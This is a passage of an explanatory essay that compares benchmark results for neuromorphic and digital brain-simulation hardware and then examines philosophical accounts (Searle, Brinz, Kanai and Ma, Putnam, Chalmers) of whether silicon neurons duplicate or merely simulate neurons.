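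*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) explains that this model became the benchmark because its neurons have a realistic number of synapses, which removes uncertainty about whether shrinking the network changed its behaviour. Larger brain networks are necessarily less densely connected, which makes them easier to simulate for their size.

Simulating ten seconds of the model's time involves about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events, each the arrival of one spike at one synapse. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it also requires 8 billion neuron updates. On average only about 25 neurons fire in a step, but the machine has to deliver each spike to nearly 4,000 synapses.

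Senk and colleagues collected the results of independent groups. The table converts their timings into acceleration factors, so a value below 1 means slower than real time. The energy figures cover running the network but not building it. Some groups used random background input and others used a constant current, which takes less computation, so small differences between their results mean little.

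| Year | Simulator | Hardware | Acceleration factor | Energy per synaptic event (µJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST | 24 conventional processors | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 6 boards of 48 chips | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | GeNN | 1 graphics processor (GPU) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 12 boards of 48 chips | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | NEST | 4 conventional processors | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | CsNN | 345 FPGAs | 4 | 0.28 |
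| 2023 | GeNN | 1 newer GPU | 3.7 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx | 35 FPGAs | 20 | 0.048 |

SpiNNaker's chips each contain up to 18 small general-purpose processor cores. Its designers intended it to run networks in real time with steps of 1 millisecond, but the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In 2018 the machine had to run the microcircuit 20 times slower than real time. By 2019 its developers had spread the work of processing spikes over more cores. They had also changed the neurons' starting voltages, because too many neurons had started above threshold and fired together in the first step. SpiNNaker then ran for 12 hours, finishing every 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds.

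The FPGA systems are fast partly because of how they handle memory and communication. CsNN regenerates connections from seeds as needed instead of storing them. neuroAIx fetches synapse data in advance and adds direct links between distant FPGAs. It simulates 15 minutes of the model's time in 45 seconds.

Each step also takes a minimum time, however fast the arithmetic is. GeNN starts four separate programs on the GPU in each step, and each start takes at least about 2.5 microseconds. Together the starts take about 10 microseconds per step, which limits the acceleration factor to about 10. At a factor of 100, the whole step would have to finish in 1 microsecond, but an older supercomputer link takes 5 microseconds to pass on a message. Senk and colleagues still think a factor of 100 is plausible for specialised digital hardware.

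All these comparisons are fair only if the machines have simulated the same network accurately. The groups check this by comparing three statistics with a reference simulation: how often neurons fire, how irregular the intervals between spikes are, and how strongly neurons' spike counts correlate. The check is fairly weak. Senk reports that when her group shuffled spike times to destroy the real correlations, it took 15 minutes of simulated time to tell the shuffled data from the original, far more than the 10 seconds common in these studies. The statistics also stayed the same when the group replaced all the synaptic weights in a population with their average. A machine can therefore pass while getting individual synapses wrong, which would matter in any simulation where learning changes the synapses.

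### The microcircuit on analog hardware

No analog system has run the full microcircuit. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports running a reduced version on a first-generation BrainScaleS wafer, because the full model needs about seven times as many synapses as the wafer has. The experimenters also had to replace the model's synapses, which inject a fixed current, with the wafer's conductance-based ones. In June 2026 Senk still listed only this reduced version for BrainScaleS.

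The wafer ran it 10,000 times faster than biology, processing up to 162 billion synaptic events per second at less than 0.012 microjoules each. That is about 16 million events per second of biological time, one sixtieth of the full model's 960 million. neuroAIx runs the full model 20 times faster than biology and handles about 19 billion events per second of real time. The wafer is therefore 500 times faster in biological time but processes only about eight times as many events, using at most a quarter of the energy per event. Its upper limit is still at least 16,000 times the 19 to 760 femtojoules per event that Senk and colleagues cite for a brain.

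*Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* attributes the speed to the emulation itself, which keeps its speedup factor of 10,000 for networks of any size that fit on the wafer. A digital machine can simulate a larger network by running more slowly, but the wafer can emulate it only if some neurons or synapses are left out.

### A fly's brain on Loihi 2

The microcircuit's connections are random, with a set probability for each pair of populations. The fruit fly network is a connectome, a map of the actual connections in a brain. The adult fly's connectome has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The model merges synapses that join the same two neurons, which leaves about 15 million connections. Most neurons have a modest number of inputs, but one has 10,356.

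In August 2025, Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran this model on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are digital and neuromorphic. Each chip has many small cores with 128 kilobytes of synapse memory per core, which was too little for the most connected neurons. To make them fit, the team stored the weights as whole numbers from −256 to 255, so that a neuron's inputs could share an entry in memory if they had the same weight. This reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165. The method depends on weights that never change, so it would not suit a network that learns.

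In the main test, random spikes stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar, and the activity spread to roughly 0.3% of the network. Loihi 2 simulated one second of the fly's neural activity in 54 milliseconds with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds (about 19 times real-time speed) and in 12 milliseconds with steps of 1 millisecond (about 81 times). Brian 2, a standard simulation program, took 4.4 seconds.

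The advantage shrank as activity rose, because Loihi 2 does more work when more neurons fire. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire 40 times a second, the chips took 5.8 seconds with the shorter steps, and Brian 2 took 14. The comparison includes no GPU simulator, although GPUs did well on the microcircuit, so it's unclear how far Loihi 2 is ahead of the best conventional hardware.

Some neurons on Loihi 2 fired at different rates from those in Brian 2, and Wang and colleagues suspected that two of their simplifications were the cause. They had clipped 1,091 extreme weights to the permitted range and applied the random spikes to g instead of directly to v. When they made the same two changes in a simulation on an ordinary computer, its average firing rates matched those of the chips. Explaining an analog chip's deviations this fully would require measuring its individual circuits.

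No one appears to have run the fly connectome on analog hardware. The connectome has fewer neurons and merged connections than a BrainScaleS wafer has neuron and synapse circuits. But the wafer lost many synapses in random networks of only 10,000 neurons, and would probably lose many in the connectome too.

### Speed and the word "neuromorphic"

Speed doesn't distinguish physical emulation from numerical simulation. neuroAIx and Loihi 2 simulate neurons numerically and run much faster than real time, while Neurogrid's analog neurons run in real time. An analog circuit's speed depends on its capacitors and currents, while a digital machine's speed depends on whether it has enough processors and how long they wait for one another.

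The word "neuromorphic" is used for both physical emulation and numerical simulation. SpiNNaker and Loihi 2 are laid out like nervous systems, with many small processors that keep their data nearby and communicate through spikes, but each processor runs a program that multiplies and adds numbers. Loihi 2 stores a neuron's membrane potential, v, as a fixed-point number and updates it once per time step. BrainScaleS also sends its spikes as digital addresses, so it differs from Loihi 2 mainly in how it implements the neuron itself.

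### An analog chip that runs a numerical solver

Analog hardware can also carry out a numerical simulation. *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) describes a chip for neural dynamical systems, which are differential equations that contain an artificial neural network. Here the equations describe how a surface deforms. A memristor is a component with an adjustable conductance, and a phase-change memristor stores that conductance by making a material more or less crystalline.

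A program that solves such equations usually adjusts its step size as it runs. It tries a step, estimates the error, and tries again with a different step size if the error is too large. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) attributes the slowness of conventional hardware at this task to these repeated checks and to data movement between memory and processor.

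The chip uses phase-change memristors to search for a step size. A phase-change memristor's conductance drifts slowly after it is set. Diao (2026) explains in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* that this drift is predictable within a certain period. The designers therefore let the conductance represent the step size, so that the drift carries out the search. Other memristors store the neural network's weights as conductances. A voltage across one of them produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up where they meet, so the array multiplies and sums without moving the weights to a processor.

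One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds, with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷. The chip is about 4 to 36 times faster than earlier specialised hardware. For complete tasks, it is reportedly 50 to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100 GPU, though this figure is based partly on simulations of the hardware. Peking University's headline about matching the speed of the human brain is misleading, because the chip reconstructs the shape of the brain's folded surface, for uses such as medical imaging, and does not simulate firing neurons. The reconstruction takes less than half a second, according to Chik (2026) in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*.

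Whether an analog chip physically emulates its target depends on which quantity in the target, if any, each changing voltage or conductance corresponds to. The voltage on a silicon neuron's capacitor represents a neuron's membrane potential. The memristor's drifting conductance is just as physical as that voltage, but it represents the size of a solver's step, which is not a property of a brain's surface.

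## What makes a copy a duplicate and not a simulation

In a silicon neuron, a voltage corresponds to the cell's voltage, while in a program on a graphics processor, only numbers do. This shared physical quantity might make the circuit a duplicate of the neuron, or the circuit might still be a simulation, though an unusually physical one. John Searle, who made the distinction between duplication and simulation famous, never said exactly what duplication requires. Philosophers have since proposed definitions that classify the same chips differently.

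### Storms, fires and causal powers

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his main thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them.

Searle added that no one expects a simulated storm to get anybody wet, a simulated fire to burn down a neighbourhood, or simulated photosynthesis to make sugar. In his view, expecting a simulated brain to produce a mind confuses simulation with duplication. But the comparison is persuasive only if understanding is like wetness rather than addition. A computer that simulates an adding machine produces real sums, and Searle himself granted that his desk adding machine could calculate. His examples don't show whether a mind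 is more like wetness or addition, so his argument depends mostly on the Chinese room thought experiment.

Searle argued that a simulated brain lacks the brain's "causal powers", meaning whatever physical and chemical workings of the brain produce mental states. He didn't limit these powers to biological cells. He thought Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff, and he considered this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than chlorophyll's. He also thought that an artificial nervous system could think if its neurons, axons and dendrites were sufficiently like ours.

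Searle gave no way to tell which causal powers matter. He said that anything capable of producing a mind must have powers equal to the brain's, and called this a trivial consequence of his view. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend him and suggest, more specifically, that consciousness depends on physical dynamics that are organised from within and grounded in metabolism. Today's silicon neurons don't meet that standard, because an external supply maintains their voltages and the chip doesn't rebuild any of its parts. Bishop and Nasuto leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness in some other kind of system.

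### The brain made of water pipes

One reply to the Chinese room was to imagine a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, synapse by synapse. Searle answered by imagining a man who operates a set of water pipes joined by valves, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain. When the man receives Chinese symbols, he looks up which valves to open and close in a program written in English. After he has turned the right valves, the Chinese answer comes out of the pipes.

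Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He also denied that they understand it together, because the man could memorise the whole layout and do the "neuron firings" in his imagination without understanding a word. In Searle's view, the pipes have the formal structure of the brain's activity but not the causal properties that matter.

Although the plumbing has a physical part for every synapse, it is closer to a numerical simulation with very large memory cells than to a physical emulation, because the man opens each valve after consulting the program and the arriving water never does. The example is therefore a weaker objection to silicon neurons than it first seems. On BrainScaleS-2, a neuron fires when its membrane voltage crosses the threshold and switches a comparator, without anyone looking up whether it should.

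A float in each tank could replace the man by opening a valve when the water reaches a certain mark. The open valve empties the tank and sends a gush of water to the tanks downstream. Since a leaky tank already obeys the membrane equation, this system would be a physical emulation of a network of integrate-and-fire neurons, with water levels instead of voltages.

Searle's appeal to memorising doesn't work against these tanks. A man who imagines them is calculating, as Huxley did with the hand-cranked calculator, and there are no water levels in his head. If he doesn't understand Chinese, then the calculation isn't enough for understanding, but the tanks could still be enough unless they contribute nothing beyond the calculation. Searle in particular can't assume that they contribute nothing more, because he held that a physical process can have powers that a calculation of it lacks.

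Searle would probably have rejected the tanks anyway, since he listed water pipes, stones and wind among the wrong kinds of stuff for a mind. That judgement about materials doesn't follow from his argument about the man. His general point, that formal properties don't guarantee causal ones, would rule out silicon neurons only if formal properties were all they shared with living neurons. They also share voltage, capacitance and current. Whether these are among the causal powers that produce understanding is the sort of question Searle left to experiment.

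### Candles and matches

Johannes Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, tries to supply the missing definition. Brinz argues that a duplicate needs only the causal powers of the original that are relevant to the phenomenon in question. A machine with every power of a Chinese speaker's brain would also have that person's memories and emotions, which aren't needed to understand Chinese. A duplicate also doesn't have to belong to the same natural kind as the original. Brinz counts a total artificial heart as a duplicate of a heart, although it is made of metal and ceramics and isn't a biological heart. Scientists already separate relevant details from irrelevant ones when they build models, so Brinz defines duplication relative to a model.

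In this account, a model is a mathematical structure together with an interpretation of which measurable properties its variables and parameters stand for, and which causal processes make them change. In Brinz's example, the classical and relativistic models of planetary motion have, to a first approximation, the same equations and describe the same positions. But the causal process is a gravitational force in the classical model and free motion through curved space in the relativistic one.

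A system simulates a target, relative to a model of that target, if its measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states. To duplicate the target, it has to meet three conditions:

1. Its measurable properties match the model's states one to one and preserve their structure.
2. These properties are the ones that the model names.
3. The processes that the model names are what change them.

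Brinz builds on Stephan Hartmann's broad definition of simulation from 1996, in which one process imitates another. In the narrowest sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a computer simulation is a program that explores a mathematical model's approximate behaviour step by step. A silicon neuron is at least a simulation by Hartmann's definition, but whether it is also something more remains to be settled.

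Brinz explains the conditions with a simple model of a forest fire. Each square of a grid holds a 0 for empty ground, a 1 for a tree or a 2 for a burning tree. At every step, trees next to a burning tree catch fire, and trees that were already burning become empty ground. A laptop can represent each square with two capacitors, charging neither for 0, only the first for 1 and only the second for 2. Nothing in the laptop burns, so it only simulates the fire.

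Suppose students put candles on a chessboard, light the middle one, and apply the rules by hand, lighting the candles next to each burning one and removing those that have burned. The board has the right properties, because it holds real burning and unburned objects. But the fire spreads through the students' decisions, so the process is wrong and the board is still a simulation. If the students instead use matches, placed so that each one ignites its neighbours, they only have to light the middle match, and heat spreads the fire as it does in a forest. Brinz counts the burning matches as a duplicate of a forest fire relative to this model.

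Searle's water pipes need a man to work the taps, just as the candles need the students. Replacing the man with floats would make the tanks run by themselves, like the matches. But the tanks would still have no voltages, because they hold water where a model of a neuron specifies electric charge.

### Six criteria for a brain

To apply the definition to brains, Brinz takes a model that Izhikevich and Edelman published in 2008. It has a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses, with two differential equations for each neuron and four for each synapse. The neuron equations resemble AdEx in having one variable for the membrane potential and another that acts against it. The synapse equations include the concentration of dopamine, a chemical signal that affects how strongly a synapse changes during learning, and the activation of an enzyme. Brinz derives six necessary conditions for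 a duplicate:

1. It contains vast numbers of objects with the measurable properties of neurons, including a suitable capacitance, potential and current, and vast numbers with those of synapses.
2. The neuron-like objects spike.
3. Their dynamics rest on the transport of ions.
4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like objects.
5. The synapse-like objects change their strength over both short and long periods.
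6. The neuron-like and synapse-like objects are appropriately connected.

A simulation does not need most of these. Izhikevich and Edelman ran their model on a cluster of 60 processors, which had no membrane potentials or dopamine.

The third condition is the one that excludes silicon neurons, and it has the weakest support. As Brinz acknowledges, Izhikevich and Edelman called their model phenomenological, meaning that they deliberately proposed no specific causal processes. To supply these, Brinz notes that the neuron equations simplify the Hodgkin-Huxley model, then reads them as describing ion channels, ion gradients and the membrane's passive electrical properties. But Hodgkin and Huxley also first presented their equations without a mechanism. If a model specifies no process, Brinz's third general condition excludes nothing, and a circuit with the right voltages and currents could pass.

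Whether a circuit counts as a duplicate also depends on how finely a model describes the process. If the model describes it as sodium ions passing through protein pores, no transistor qualifies. If the model describes it as charges crossing an energy barrier with the help of heat, there is a good case that Hynna and Boahen's eight-transistor channel qualifies, because such barriers set the rates in both the silicon and the protein. If the model describes it only as a current discharging a capacitance, even a capacitor and a resistor would duplicate a resting membrane. Brinz's definition leaves the choice of description to the scientists who decide what is relevant to the phenomenon.

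Some laboratory devices come closer to the biology. Brinz cites proposals for neuromorphic chips that process signals using ion concentration gradients, and a 2024 device in which moving ions imitate how dendrites combine signals. In 2020, Keene and colleagues connected an organic electronic device directly to dopamine-releasing cells, creating a partly living synapse whose strength changed in response to the dopamine. These devices use some of the right chemistry on a very small scale. A device that moves ions satisfies the third condition as Brinz words it, but his fuller description of the process includes voltage-gated channels and gradients maintained by active transport. The 2020 synapse meets the dopamine condition with the help of living cells.

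Brinz says existing technologies seem to meet each condition individually, except possibly the sixth, though no machine comes close to meeting them all. His example for large numbers of neurons is wrong. He credits SpiNNaker2 with up to 10 million hardware neurons, but the title of the paper he cites describes 10 million processor cores. These calculate neurons numerically, so they don't have the capacitance and potential that the first condition requires. Neurogrid's million analog neurons would have been a better example.

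### A looser test for computations

Perhaps it is enough for a machine to duplicate what the brain computes, without duplicating its biology. Brinz treats this as a separate question with a different test, because computations don't depend on a particular medium. For example, an AND gate gives a 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Engineers usually build it with voltages, but a magnetic version is equally an AND gate, so Brinz says each duplicates the other as a computation.

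To duplicate a computation, a copy can use any measurable properties, as long as it has one for each variable. Each property must change in proportion to its variable, so if the variable rises by 50%, the property must too. The copy can also use any physical process that has the structure the model requires. A one-tape Turing machine can calculate whatever a two-tape machine can, but it doesn't duplicate the two-tape machine because it lacks the second tape.

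Brinz applies this test to artificial neural networks, the most prominent family of models of neural computation. Each unit j in such a network has an activation

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ji x_i)

Here the x_i are the activations of the units that feed into unit j, the w_ji are the connection weights, and φ is a fixed function. A duplicate needs a measurable property for every activation and every weight, and the parts that carry activations must act locally on the adjacent parts that carry weights. A teaching device from 2023 does this with wood and string, using the displacement of its levers to represent the activations and the positions of its pulleys to represent the weights.

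A GPU fails the test because it typically stores each value as 32 bits, and the number of bits set to 1 doesn't grow with the value. In the usual format, the number 1 has seven bits set to 1, and the number 2 has only one. If a charged capacitor represents a 1 bit, doubling the value from 1 to 2 reduces the number of charged capacitors from seven to one. The GPU's wiring also fails the test, because the memory cells for two connected units are in no closer causal contact than those for two unconnected units.

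Brinz favours analog chips that use memristors as synapses as candidates for duplication. He argues that chips that couple their neurons directly to such synapses could duplicate small networks. He treats a memristor's resistance as the synaptic weight, but in an array that multiplies voltages by conductances, the conductance increases with the weight.

But strict proportionality excludes too much. The capacitor voltage in Hynna and Boahen's channel represents the logarithm of the fraction of open gating particles, so doubling that fraction adds a fixed amount to the voltage instead of doubling it. The circuit would fail the test for this variable, even though it is analog and follows the physics of channels more closely than most. A more plausible test would require the physical quantity to rise smoothly and consistently with the variable, which would still exclude the GPU's bits.

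### The tests applied to the hardware

Brinz doesn't judge Neurogrid or BrainScaleS-2. The table applies his conditions to them, using what is known about their circuits.

| System | Properties of neurons and synapses | Ion and dopamine processes | Computation of a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahowald and Douglas's neuron of 1991 | Yes for one neuron, with voltages about ten times larger | No | Too small to test, as it is a single neuron |
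| Neurogrid | Yes for neurons, but many synapses share a circuit | No | Only if the connections that share a circuit may have equal weights |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Yes for neurons, and briefly for each synapse when a spike arrives | No | Arguably yes, for small networks with fixed weights |
| Simulation on a GPU | No | No | No |
| Ion-based devices | Some of them, in small devices | Ions but not dopamine | Possibly, for small networks |
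| Dopamine-mediated device | Some of those of a synapse | Dopamine, from living cells | Too small to test, as it is a single synapse |

None of the systems duplicates a brain. BrainScaleS-2 is the hardest to classify under the looser test because it stores weights and routes spikes digitally.

The stored weights are less of a problem than they appear. The bit pattern isn't proportional to the weight, but it produces a current pulse whose height is, without anyone having to interpret the pattern. Because the pulse is brief, most of the time no quantity in the synapse is proportional to the weight. The synapse still has a lasting disposition to deliver a pulse of a certain height when a spike arrives, and an experimenter can measure it. That seems good enough, since the strength of a living synapse also shows only when a spike arrives. The weights aren't continuous, because the pulse has only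 64 possible heights, but this is acceptable for a model that tolerates small errors.

The routing is harder to reconcile with Brinz's requirement that chips couple neurons directly to synapses, because BrainScaleS-2 has a router between the sending neuron and the synapse. On the receiving side, the synapse acts directly on the neuron through the wire in its column. The objection to the GPU was that connected units were in no closer contact than unconnected ones. This isn't true of BrainScaleS-2, where each synapse responds only to the neuron whose address it holds, so the chip fulfills the purpose of the requirement even though it doesn't meet it literally.

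Learning on the chip does fail the test for duplication, because a digital processor calculates the new weights rather than the circuit's own physics producing them.

### Objections to Brinz

Whether a silicon neuron duplicates a biological neuron depends on the model. Brinz argues that the model doesn't have to be in anyone's mind. For example, a student who is only playing with matches still produces a duplicate of the fire. Simulations also depend on a model, and some choice of relevant details is unavoidable. One target can have quite different duplicates. A total artificial heart duplicates the flow of blood, while a heart 3D-printed from human tissue can't pump properly but duplicates the organ's anatomy and immunological properties.

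This defence works for hearts because we know what we want from a heart. People disagree about which model of a mind describes what matters. A silicon neuron would be a duplicate under an electrical model but not under a biochemical one. Brinz has therefore made Searle's question more precise without answering it.

Another objection is that no physical system matches a mathematical model exactly. Brinz answers that a model comes with a margin of error, stated or implied, and that a duplicate has to stay within it. The circuits on analog chips still differ from one another after calibration. These differences may fall within the margin for a model of average firing rates but outside it for a model that depends on exact spike times, so the same chip can be a duplicate for one purpose and not for the other.

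Brinz also argues that a fire in Germany can duplicate one in Portugal without Germany duplicating Portugal, because a model that ignores everything except the fires supports conclusions only about fires. Similarly, the AdEx model describes a membrane's voltage and spikes, so a silicon neuron that satisfies it duplicates those aspects of a neuron, not the whole cell.

A defender of digital simulation might say that a stored number is a higher-level property of many capacitors, just as temperature is a higher-level property of many molecules. Brinz doesn't object to higher-level properties, but he replies that hotter and colder differ whatever scale we use, while the number a bit pattern represents depends on a coding convention. Under a different convention, the same pattern could stand for a smaller number.

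This is true of someone who reads the memory from outside, but the processor's circuits for adding and comparing treat the patterns in one fixed way. If a simulated membrane potential exceeds the threshold, the program registers a spike, whatever anyone takes the bits to mean. So the machine itself gives the patterns an order. But it has no single quantity that rises with the simulated voltage, and Brinz doesn't fully explain why a computation should need one.

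The last objection draws on David Chalmers, who argues that virtual objects really exist. If they do, a brain simulation might contain virtual neurons with virtual voltages, which would make it a virtual duplicate. Brinz replies that even Chalmers doesn't equate virtual properties with the physical ones they mirror, so the objection fails if a duplicate must have an actual voltage. Computations can use any property, so Brinz needs a different argument for them. It is disputed whether virtual events cause anything, and it is unclear which virtual objects a calculation would create, since the same grid of 0s, 1s and 2s could describe burning trees or infected patients.

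### Realization without duplication

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, think that duplication is more than consciousness requires. They define four relations that a machine can have to a brain or to a computation:

- In external simulation, an observer interprets the machine's states as representing the brain's states.
- In implementation, the machine's physical states change in step with those of a computation. This has to hold for all the inputs and disturbances that the computation covers, and not just for one recorded run.
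- In intrinsic realization, the machine implements the computation, and the states involved are the machine's own. They are distinctions that affect how it behaves, and not groupings that an observer has chosen.
- In duplication, the machine also reproduces the brain's relevant physical constitution.

Kanai and Ma argue that only intrinsic realization matters. If consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, then a machine that realizes the organisation of a conscious brain has the same conscious properties, whatever it is made of. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, and most of their work goes into defining "the same organisation".

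They illustrate it with a system that has two binary variables, x and y, an input u, and x as its output. At each step, the new x is the old y, and the new y is 1 if the old x and u differ and 0 if they are equal. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

Three machines can give the same outputs but respond differently to interference. The first has a register for x and another for y, and it overwrites both at every step. The second has no loop and computes each successive value of x and y in a separate component that it uses only once. The third looks up the output in a table of all possible input histories. If an experimenter holds y at 0 from the first step on, the first machine outputs 0 at every step. To get the same effect in the second machine, the experimenter has to fix a whole series of components. The experimenter can't do this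 to the third machine, because its table doesn't store y. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the machine with registers realizes the original organisation.

A silicon neuron does well by this standard. Its membrane is a single lasting part, and an experimenter can hold its voltage fixed, as a physiologist can clamp a cell's. An ordinary simulation may also do well, because it stores each neuron's potential at a memory location that it updates at every step, and changing the stored number changes the later spikes. Kanai and Ma leave open whether ordinary computers can realize a brain's organisation, whereas Brinz rules out digital duplicates of neural networks even under the looser test. This is the main practical difference between the two accounts, since Brinz also allows that duplicating the brain's computations may be enough for many cognitive abilities.

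Kanai and Ma answer Searle's storm example by arguing that simulated water can't wet the computer but might still make a simulated body float. Anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious should therefore say which part of the brain's organisation is missing. If ion chemistry or metabolism matters, it belongs in the description of what the machine has to realize, and a machine without it doesn't meet that description. This is a fair demand, but it applies equally to anyone who claims that a chip is conscious. They would have to show that the organisation they describe leaves out nothing important. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have shown that consciousness depends only on organisation.

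Their theory doesn't fully cover analog hardware because they work out the mathematics only for deterministic systems with a finite number of states and discrete time steps, whereas neurons and silicon neurons are continuous and noisy. They add that a close match in organisation closely preserves consciousness if small differences in organisation make only small differences to consciousness, but it is unknown whether brains meet that condition.

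The other gap concerns the level of detail, because a computer has one organisation at the level of its transistors and another at the level of the neurons it simulates. Under integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, only one level counts, and it is usually in the hardware. Kanai and Ma allow that several levels might count, but they have no rule for choosing among them. The choice may matter less for a silicon neuron, because the voltage that represents the membrane potential is also a quantity in the hardware.

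### Matching causes in a different material

The category of analog simulation, described in Trenholme's *Analog Simulation* (1994), fits silicon neurons better than either of Searle's categories. Trenholme argued that the distinction between analog and symbolic simulation is more fundamental than the one between analog and digital representation. In an analog simulation, the causes and effects in the simulating process match, or nearly match, those in the process being simulated. In a symbolic simulation, the hardware's states correspond to a theory, which in turn corresponds to the world.

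The bench circuit is an analog simulation in this sense, because its charge, voltage and leak current affect one another as a cell's do. The water tanks with floats would also qualify, so Trenholme's category is broader than Brinz's duplication, which also requires the right properties and processes. Matching equations are not enough for Trenholme's category, however, and Huxley's calculator doesn't qualify because it had no leak that its results could affect.

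BrainScaleS-2 simulates neurons' membranes and synaptic currents with analog circuits, and it simulates learning symbolically, using a processor that calculates new weights.

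## Whether analog circuits compute only relative to an observer

A silicon neuron's voltage rises, leaks and resets whether or not anyone is watching. Engineers also say that the circuit computes, but some philosophers hold that this is true only because somebody chooses to interpret the circuit that way. If they are right about analog circuits as well as digital ones, nobody can explain a mind by what such a chip computes.

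### Searle's wall

Searle had used the Chinese room to argue that symbols alone don't produce meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he added that a system's physical properties aren't enough to make any of its states symbols.

A digital computer needs only states to which someone can assign 0s and 1s. These can be states of voltages, cogs, water or trained pigeons. Searle contrasted this with a carburettor, which can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. People can assign 0s and 1s to the states of any object. Searle said that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same form as the program.

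Searle accepted that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall. His deeper point was that being a symbol is observer-relative: something is a symbol only under an interpretation that someone assigns, whereas it has mass regardless. Similarly, a chair-shaped object found in nature functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. The user of an ordinary computer supplies the interpretation. Without an interpreter, Searle wrote, "there is no computation, just an electronic circuit". A brain has no such user, so he thought that calling it a computer explains nothing about how it works.

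Describing a silicon neuron as just an electronic circuit leaves out less than the same description of a digital computer would. The neuron's designers wanted something that charges, leaks and fires, and these are physical effects, like a carburettor's. Pigeons could peck out the steps of Huxley's calculation, but their pecking would not charge a capacitor. Searle's argument concerns machines defined by 0s and 1s, so it doesn't settle whether a machine whose variables are physical quantities computes only relative to an observer.

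### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam had reached a similar conclusion in more detail in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). His argument concerns finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs it for an automaton that alternates between states A and B:

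1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and divide the time into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Radiation and gravity from outside keep altering the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let s1 be the set of total states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on. These sets don't overlap.
3. Define the physical state a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and the physical state b as "s2, s4 or s6".
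4. The rock now goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

The recipe works for any automaton without inputs and for almost any object. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds. Putnam also argued that any object implements every automaton whose inputs and outputs it matches, whatever happens inside the object.

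Chalmers objects that Putnam's groupings, a and b, only describe what happened. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go on to b whenever it was in state a, however it got there. A slightly different environment at 12:03 could have sent it into a different state. An automaton may also have rules for states that it never reaches on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that the groupings are artificial, because it is hard to say objectively which groupings are natural.

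The bench circuit, with its capacitor, resistor and comparator, passes Chalmers's test. At an input of 200 picoamperes, it fires after 27.7 milliseconds. At 400 picoamperes it would fire after 9.4 milliseconds, and at 100 its voltage would level off 10 millivolts above rest, below the 15-millivolt threshold. An experimenter can check this by changing the current. A signal generator that replays a recording of the 200-picoampere run produces the same voltages, but it would produce them whatever the input, so it does not implement the neuron model.

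A numerical simulation also passes this test, because changing the stored input from 200 to 400 makes the calculated spike occur earlier. Chalmers's reply therefore applies equally to emulation and simulation.

### How much the conditionals exclude

Chalmers found that too many objects still satisfy these conditionals. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it can implement every automaton without inputs. If it also keeps a record of all its inputs, it implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. Such an object that always outputs 0 would therefore implement a program that tests whether each number is prime and outputs 0 either way.

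Chalmers therefore requires the automaton's state to have several components, each in its own region of the physical system, with rules for how they affect one another. To meet this requirement trivially, each part of an object would have to record the previous state of every other part. An object with three parts would triple in size at every step and reach about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers considers it a flaw in the definition that such an object is even conceivable, but the flaw doesn't matter in practice.

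Silicon neurons fit the requirement well, since each membrane has its own capacitor. But components in the theory have a finite number of values, and Chalmers leaves open whether the theory can capture a continuous organisation. Noise also weakens the fit, because a silicon neuron that normally fires but stays silent in 4 runs out of 100 satisfies its conditionals only with a certain probability.

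*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) answers Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's: for a limited time, every open system implements the trace of a program, the sequence of states on one run. This would matter if experience depended only on what actually happens. Suppose someone disables a synapse on a chip, and no spike would have used that synapse during the run. The neurons' voltages could stay exactly the same, yet the network would no longer implement the same automaton, and it seems strange that this should alter an experience. Chalmers acknowledges a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin and leaves it for separate treatment. The puzzle is serious for computational theories of consciousness, but it gives no reason to think that the rock computes.

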